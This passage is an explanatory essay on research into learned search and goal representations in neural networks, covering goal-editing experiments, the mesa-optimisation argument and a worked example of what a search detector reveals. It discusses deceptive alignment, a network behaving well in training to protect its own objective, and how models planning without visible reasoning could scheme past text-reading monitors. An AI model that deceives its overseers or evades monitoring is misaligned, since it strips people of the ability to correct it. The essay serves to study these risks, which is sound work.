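Researchers have recently edited goals in much larger models. *Editing the Goal* (Perales Valdes and Garg, 2026) studies π0.5 in simulation. This model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Such models often ignore the instruction. In one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts without an instruction. The researchers therefore chose six scenes where it needed the instruction, such as a scene with two identical bowls, one on a stove and the other on a cabinet.

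The researchers told the robot to take the bowl on the stove, then replaced the features of the word "stove" in the first layer with those of "wooden cabinet". The robot took the bowl on the cabinet in all 20 attempts, while random features never had this effect. With the same settings, the edit worked in 8 to 20 of 20 attempts across the six scenes, although in one scene random features also worked in 5 to 14. Adding twice the average difference between the two words' activations, without using features, worked in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts in the two bowl scenes.

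Editing the first layer is almost the same as typing another word, so the results for later layers are more interesting. Replacing the word's activations to redirect the robot worked up to layer 6 when the two instructions differed in an object's location, but only up to layer 2 when they differed in which object to take. When the researchers also replaced the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, the edit worked up to layer 13. The goal therefore spreads through the network. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that editing one layer restored the chosen task after the experimenters had replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, so the edit did not have to override a competing instruction.

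Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes code. They ran it on pairs of prompts. In one pair, for example, the first prompt asked for a palindrome check in C++ and the second for a check for repeated letters in Python. They then trained a filter to find the attention heads whose outputs, when copied from the first run to the second, would make the model start writing a palindrome check in Python. The filter selected 122 heads. Because the languages differ, these heads had to carry the task and not the particular symbols.

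The researchers then used longer prompts that listed two to four operations. They recorded the heads' outputs just before the model wrote an operation in one language, then copied them into a program in another language. When they took the outputs at the line's indentation, the model carried out the copied operation in 96% of cases. Another language model judged the results and accepted partial versions of the operation. This is the clearest evidence so far that a network can represent what to do separately from how to do it.

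But the model also holds the goal outside the 122 heads. When the researchers stopped those heads from reading the task description, the model still usually wrote the right operation. Its success fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt instead of carrying its goal forward, compares the task with the code written so far, and does what remains. Their evidence is that the model switched to a different operation when they changed what the heads read from the task description halfway through the original one. If they are right, the target of such a model is largely the text of its prompt, and an edit elsewhere has to be repeated as the model writes. This is convenient when the goal comes from the user, but it offers little help with a goal that training has built into the weights, which is the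 case Wentworth's proposal was meant for.

### Which parts of the proposal have evidence?

None of the networks with an editable target has been shown to search. The evidence of search is best for the Sokoban network, but it doesn't offer a clean test of whether a search can be given a new target, because every level it trained on had the same goal of getting boxes onto targets. Experimenters can move a target on the board, but this only changes the input. They can overwrite the planned route, but this changes the result of the search, not its goal. To make the network push boxes into corners instead, they would have to change the many kernels that start paths at targets and stop them at walls, and those kernels also do the searching.

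Even the network's estimate of its future reward may not contain a separate goal. Taufeeque and colleagues think the estimate is probably a count of the active squares in the path channels, which would measure how much of the plan remains.

There is good evidence for part of the proposal, namely that some networks represent what to do next and that experimenters can find and overwrite that representation, at least partly. There is no good evidence yet that a trained network combines such a representation with a general-purpose search, or that anyone can connect a search to a concept as abstract as what people want.

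The last step may also be harder than the successful edits suggest. In nearly all of them, the experimenters took the new target from an example, such as a maze with the cheese elsewhere, a different instruction or an agent trained on another reward. To get a target like "what the user intends", they could compare prompts where a model follows the user's intention with prompts where it follows only the literal request. But the difference might equally represent caution, politeness or a wish for approval, and a model whose search aimed at any of these could pass every test the experimenters thought to run.

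## What does finding search, or not finding it, say about danger?

Wentworth proposed retargeting a network's search as a remedy for networks that pursue the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier explained why a network that searches might do so. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. The network searches.
2. Its search serves an objective that the network represents.
3. Training rewards behaviour without checking the objective behind it, so the network's objective may differ from the one its programmers trained it on.
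4. In new situations the two objectives favour different actions, and the network competently pursues its own.
5. This does serious harm, for example because a powerful search finds extreme actions that the programmers never intended.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate steps 3 and 4 with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so an agent that looks for red things would earn the same reward as one that looks for doors. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the doors or to the red objects. It may also get lost, in which case it would fail without competently pursuing a wrong objective.

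If a detector finds search in this agent, that is direct evidence that the agent searches and indirect evidence that it will stay competent in new mazes. It does not show that the agent represents an objective, that the objective is wrong, or that pursuing it would do harm. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things could run the same search and differ only in what they count as the goal, so a test that looks only at structure would give the same result for both. Painting the doors blue would tell them apart without decoding, but the experimenter would first have to suspect that colour matters.

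The link between search and competence in new situations comes from a simple model in the same paper. Suppose there are *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies *P* bits of optimisation in total. It spends *f*(*x*) of them on building a search that supplies *x* bits every time it runs, and spreads the rest evenly over the situations as stored rules. Each situation then gets

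(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and a search that supplies 10 bits for each situation uses 400 of them. With ten situations, stored rules alone supply 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 bits for each, while the network with search gets 600 ÷ 10 + 10 = 70. With 1,000 situations, rules alone supply 1 bit for each, and the network with search gets 10.6. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on many questionable assumptions, but it still gives a reason to expect search in systems that must handle widely varied situations. They suggest restricting a system's tasks as one way to make learned optimisers less likely.

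### Search with little danger

Search may matter little by itself, as the chess network Leela shows. Leela looks ahead and may well compare several lines of play, but it can only rate moves and estimate the result of the game. If its search aimed at collecting pawns instead of winning, it would lose more games but do no other damage. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures generalise to the real world, and nothing suggests that Leela's do.

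In the post about the team's chess experiments, Jenner calls the results "only mildly useful for AI safety", while noting that the co-authors might disagree. Jenner says this because the usual safety arguments concern a search that has a compact, explicit objective and that someone might be able to retarget. Jenner did not expect to find such a search in Leela, which could search without representing the aim of winning anywhere.

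Jenner also found it surprisingly easy to get decent evidence of look-ahead without understanding much about Leela's algorithms. This is encouraging for attempts to detect search without decoding a network. But Jenner doubted that a vague, high-level understanding would be directly useful for safety if researchers never reached a more detailed one.

Many possible searches have no single overall objective. A chess network might discard moves that lose a piece, rank the rest by king safety and then play whichever looks most natural, without representing any goal that these steps serve. The Sokoban network is a similar real case, since no single place in it stores its preference for reaching targets. If most learned searches are like this, finding one often won't show what the network is aiming for or where someone could change that aim.

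A system without an explicit objective may still be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues regard people as learned optimisers produced by evolution. As an example of a mismatch, they note that people may decide not to have children, although evolution selected for reproduction. Yet probably no part of the brain encodes a single objective for the rest to maximise. If so, people would not count as optimisers on a strict reading of the definition, even though they pursue goals well enough to worry about.

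### Danger without search

Stored rules can also steer a network towards a bad outcome. Suppose a small network plays a game in which keys open chests, and the training levels always have more chests than keys. "Go to the nearest key" is then a good rule. In a level with twenty keys and two chests, the same rule makes the network keep collecting keys it cannot use. The network makes the same mistake as the red-seeker, but without comparing plans. GPT-OSS-20B behaved a little like this on its grids, sometimes picking up a key when there was no door.

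Demski, who drew the distinction between selection and control, argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that a system that searches and one that only controls are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same. Demski also doubts that anyone can say where search ends. Methods that improve one answer step by step, methods that calculate a solution directly, and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of stored questions, all fall between brute-force search and a lookup table.

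One objection is that training would not lead a network to memorise effective strategies for a goal that nobody trained it to pursue. Demski replies that real networks compress what they learn into simpler strategies instead of storing separate answers like a lookup table. A simple strategy can work on every training example but generalise in the wrong direction. Some strategies, such as gathering resources, also help with almost any goal, so a network could learn them without working out why they help.

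Demski also gives a reason to worry less about such systems. Unless a network has compressed its strategies around an explicit objective, one kind of misbehaviour is little reason to expect another that serves the same end. The network that collects too many keys will not stop people from hiding them unless it happens to have learned a rule for that. A network that searched for ways to get keys might find this tactic without having learned such a rule, if its search covered actions of that kind.

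The disagreement is therefore largely about whether stored rules can work as well as search in situations that training did not cover. They clearly can in narrow settings. In varied settings, the number of rules needed grows quickly unless the network finds some shortcut, so search is still a useful warning sign. It is a warning sign because it suggests flexibility, so a network that showed the same flexibility without any recognisable search would be just as concerning.

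Richard Ngo objected that Demski's category of learned controllers includes any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding policies that are completely "myopic". A system that only answers the current question is not steering the world in any direction, even if its answers are bad. Demski did not settle on a definition of "myopic", but under the revision, how far ahead a system looks also matters.

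### What would a proven absence of search show?

Proof that a network does not search would suggest that it generalises less well, which could make *deceptive alignment* less likely. Hubinger and colleagues use this term for a network behaving well during training in order to protect a different objective of its own. In Demski's summary, this requires an optimiser with the wrong objective, an objective that extends over many rounds of training, and a network that understands the training process and its own place in it. It is hard to see how a few stored rules could produce all of this in situations the network had never encountered.

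But search may not be necessary even here. Demski points out that a network could store knowledge of its goal separately from knowledge of the world and combine the two by direct calculation, much as someone can solve an equation without trying numbers. Training could then raise the network's score by improving its knowledge of the world while leaving a wrong goal in place. Proving that a network does no search should therefore lower the probability of deception, but not to zero. No existing method can prove this for a large network.

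### Overridden search and search outside the forward pass

A network can also find a plan and then do something else, as Leela does when its last layers override a winning move. An alarm that responds to dangerous candidate plans could go off even when the network is working as intended, because a network that reliably rejects harmful plans may have to represent them to do so. A later heuristic could also replace a safe plan found by search with a harmful one.

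Language models can search over many forward passes without searching within any single one. If a user asks for ten plans, a rating for each and a final choice, the model can write the candidates and their scores as text, so each forward pass only has to produce the next token. A team of agents can also divide the work, with one model proposing plans, another scoring them and an ordinary program choosing the highest-scoring one. A test of either model's activations could correctly find no search, even though the team searches.

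Current systems can do most of their deliberate planning in written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a transformer's long chains of consecutive reasoning must pass through the text it writes, because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers. To the extent that this is true, a monitor can read the plan, which is much easier than finding it in activations. However, a written plan may leave out some of the reasoning behind an action.

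In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture. As models work out more without writing it down, a monitor that reads only text can miss more, so oversight depends more on tests of activations and behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen warn that unwritten planning could allow a model to scheme without alerting external monitors.

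However, a model that solves a problem without writing out the steps is not necessarily searching. Claude Opus 4.5 did arithmetic in stages within one forward pass, but it had no alternatives to compare. The institute's finding therefore makes a good search detector more valuable, but it is not much evidence that the detector would find any search.

### How much should a positive result change the estimate?

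Nobody has measured the quantities needed to turn a positive result into a probability of harm. A calculation can still show which of them matter most. **All the numbers in it are invented.**

Suppose that 20% of 10,000 networks search, and that 5% of those would competently pursue a harmful goal after release, compared with 1% of the others. A detector gives a positive result for 80% of the networks that search and 10% of those that do not. Both rates are the same for harmful and harmless networks.

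| | Networks | Positive results | Harmful networks | Harmful networks with a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2,000 | 1,600 | 100 | 80 |
| Do not search | 8,000 | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,400 | 180 | 88 |

Before the test, the probability that a given network is harmful is 180 ÷ 10,000 = 1.8%. A positive result roughly doubles that to 88 ÷ 2,400 = 3.7%, which is still low. The same result raises the probability that the network searches from 20% to 67%, so it is fairly good evidence of search but much weaker evidence of danger.

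Of the 7,600 networks that test negative, 92 are harmful, so a negative result lowers the probability of harm only to 1.2%. Those 92 are more than half of all the harmful networks. They include 20 that search but that the detector misses, and 72 that do harm without searching.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Assumption | Probability of harm before the test | After a positive result |
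|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| The detector makes no mistakes | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Networks that do not search are harmful just as often (5%) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| The detector finds only 40% of the harmful networks that search | 1.8% | 2.0% |

In this example, even a perfect detector cannot raise the probability that a network is harmful above 5%, because 95% of the networks that search are harmless. If networks that do not search are harmful equally often, finding search does not change that probability at all. The last row could apply if harmful networks tended to search in unusual ways, or if training against the detector had made their search harder to detect. The test would then be nearly useless for finding harmful networks, but it would still work well on the harmless ones that researchers are most likely to practise on.

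A test of the network's goal would help more. Suppose a second test flags 80% of harmful networks and 10% of harmless ones, regardless of the first test's result. Applied to the 2,400 networks with a positive first result, it would flag about 70 of the 88 harmful ones and 231 of the 2,312 harmless ones. The probability of harm for a network flagged by both tests would be 70 ÷ 301, or about 23%. The second test alone would give about 13%, which is more than a perfect search detector could give. But the second test would have to identify harmful goals, including ones its designers had not thought of, and no such test exists.

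### What else would someone need to know?

Someone who has found search in a particular network needs at least four further facts to judge the danger. They differ in how much of the network's content someone has to read:

| Further fact | Why it matters | What someone has to read |
|---|---|---|
| What the network searches over | Chess moves can do little damage, while commands to a computer can do a lot | The meaning of at least some candidates, unless the network's possible outputs already limit them |
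| What it searches for | This separates the door-seeker from the red-seeker | The objective, if there is one; otherwise someone must find situations where the possible goals lead to different actions |
| How far ahead it looks | Behaving well now to gain something much later requires a long horizon | Often little, because an experimenter can measure how far ahead early activations affect later steps |
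| Whether the output follows | A later part of the network may override the plan | The location of a candidate or its score, but not necessarily its meaning |

Structural methods are best suited to the last two, which mostly concern how capable the search is. The first two have more to do with the harm it could cause and usually require some knowledge of content.

Sometimes we can tell what options a network's search is choosing between without looking inside the network. Leela only rates chess moves, so its search cannot choose anything else. But a language model that can run programs and send messages could be searching over words in a poem, ways to fix a bug or ways to avoid a monitor. A detector that finds the same structure in all three cases cannot show which one it has found.
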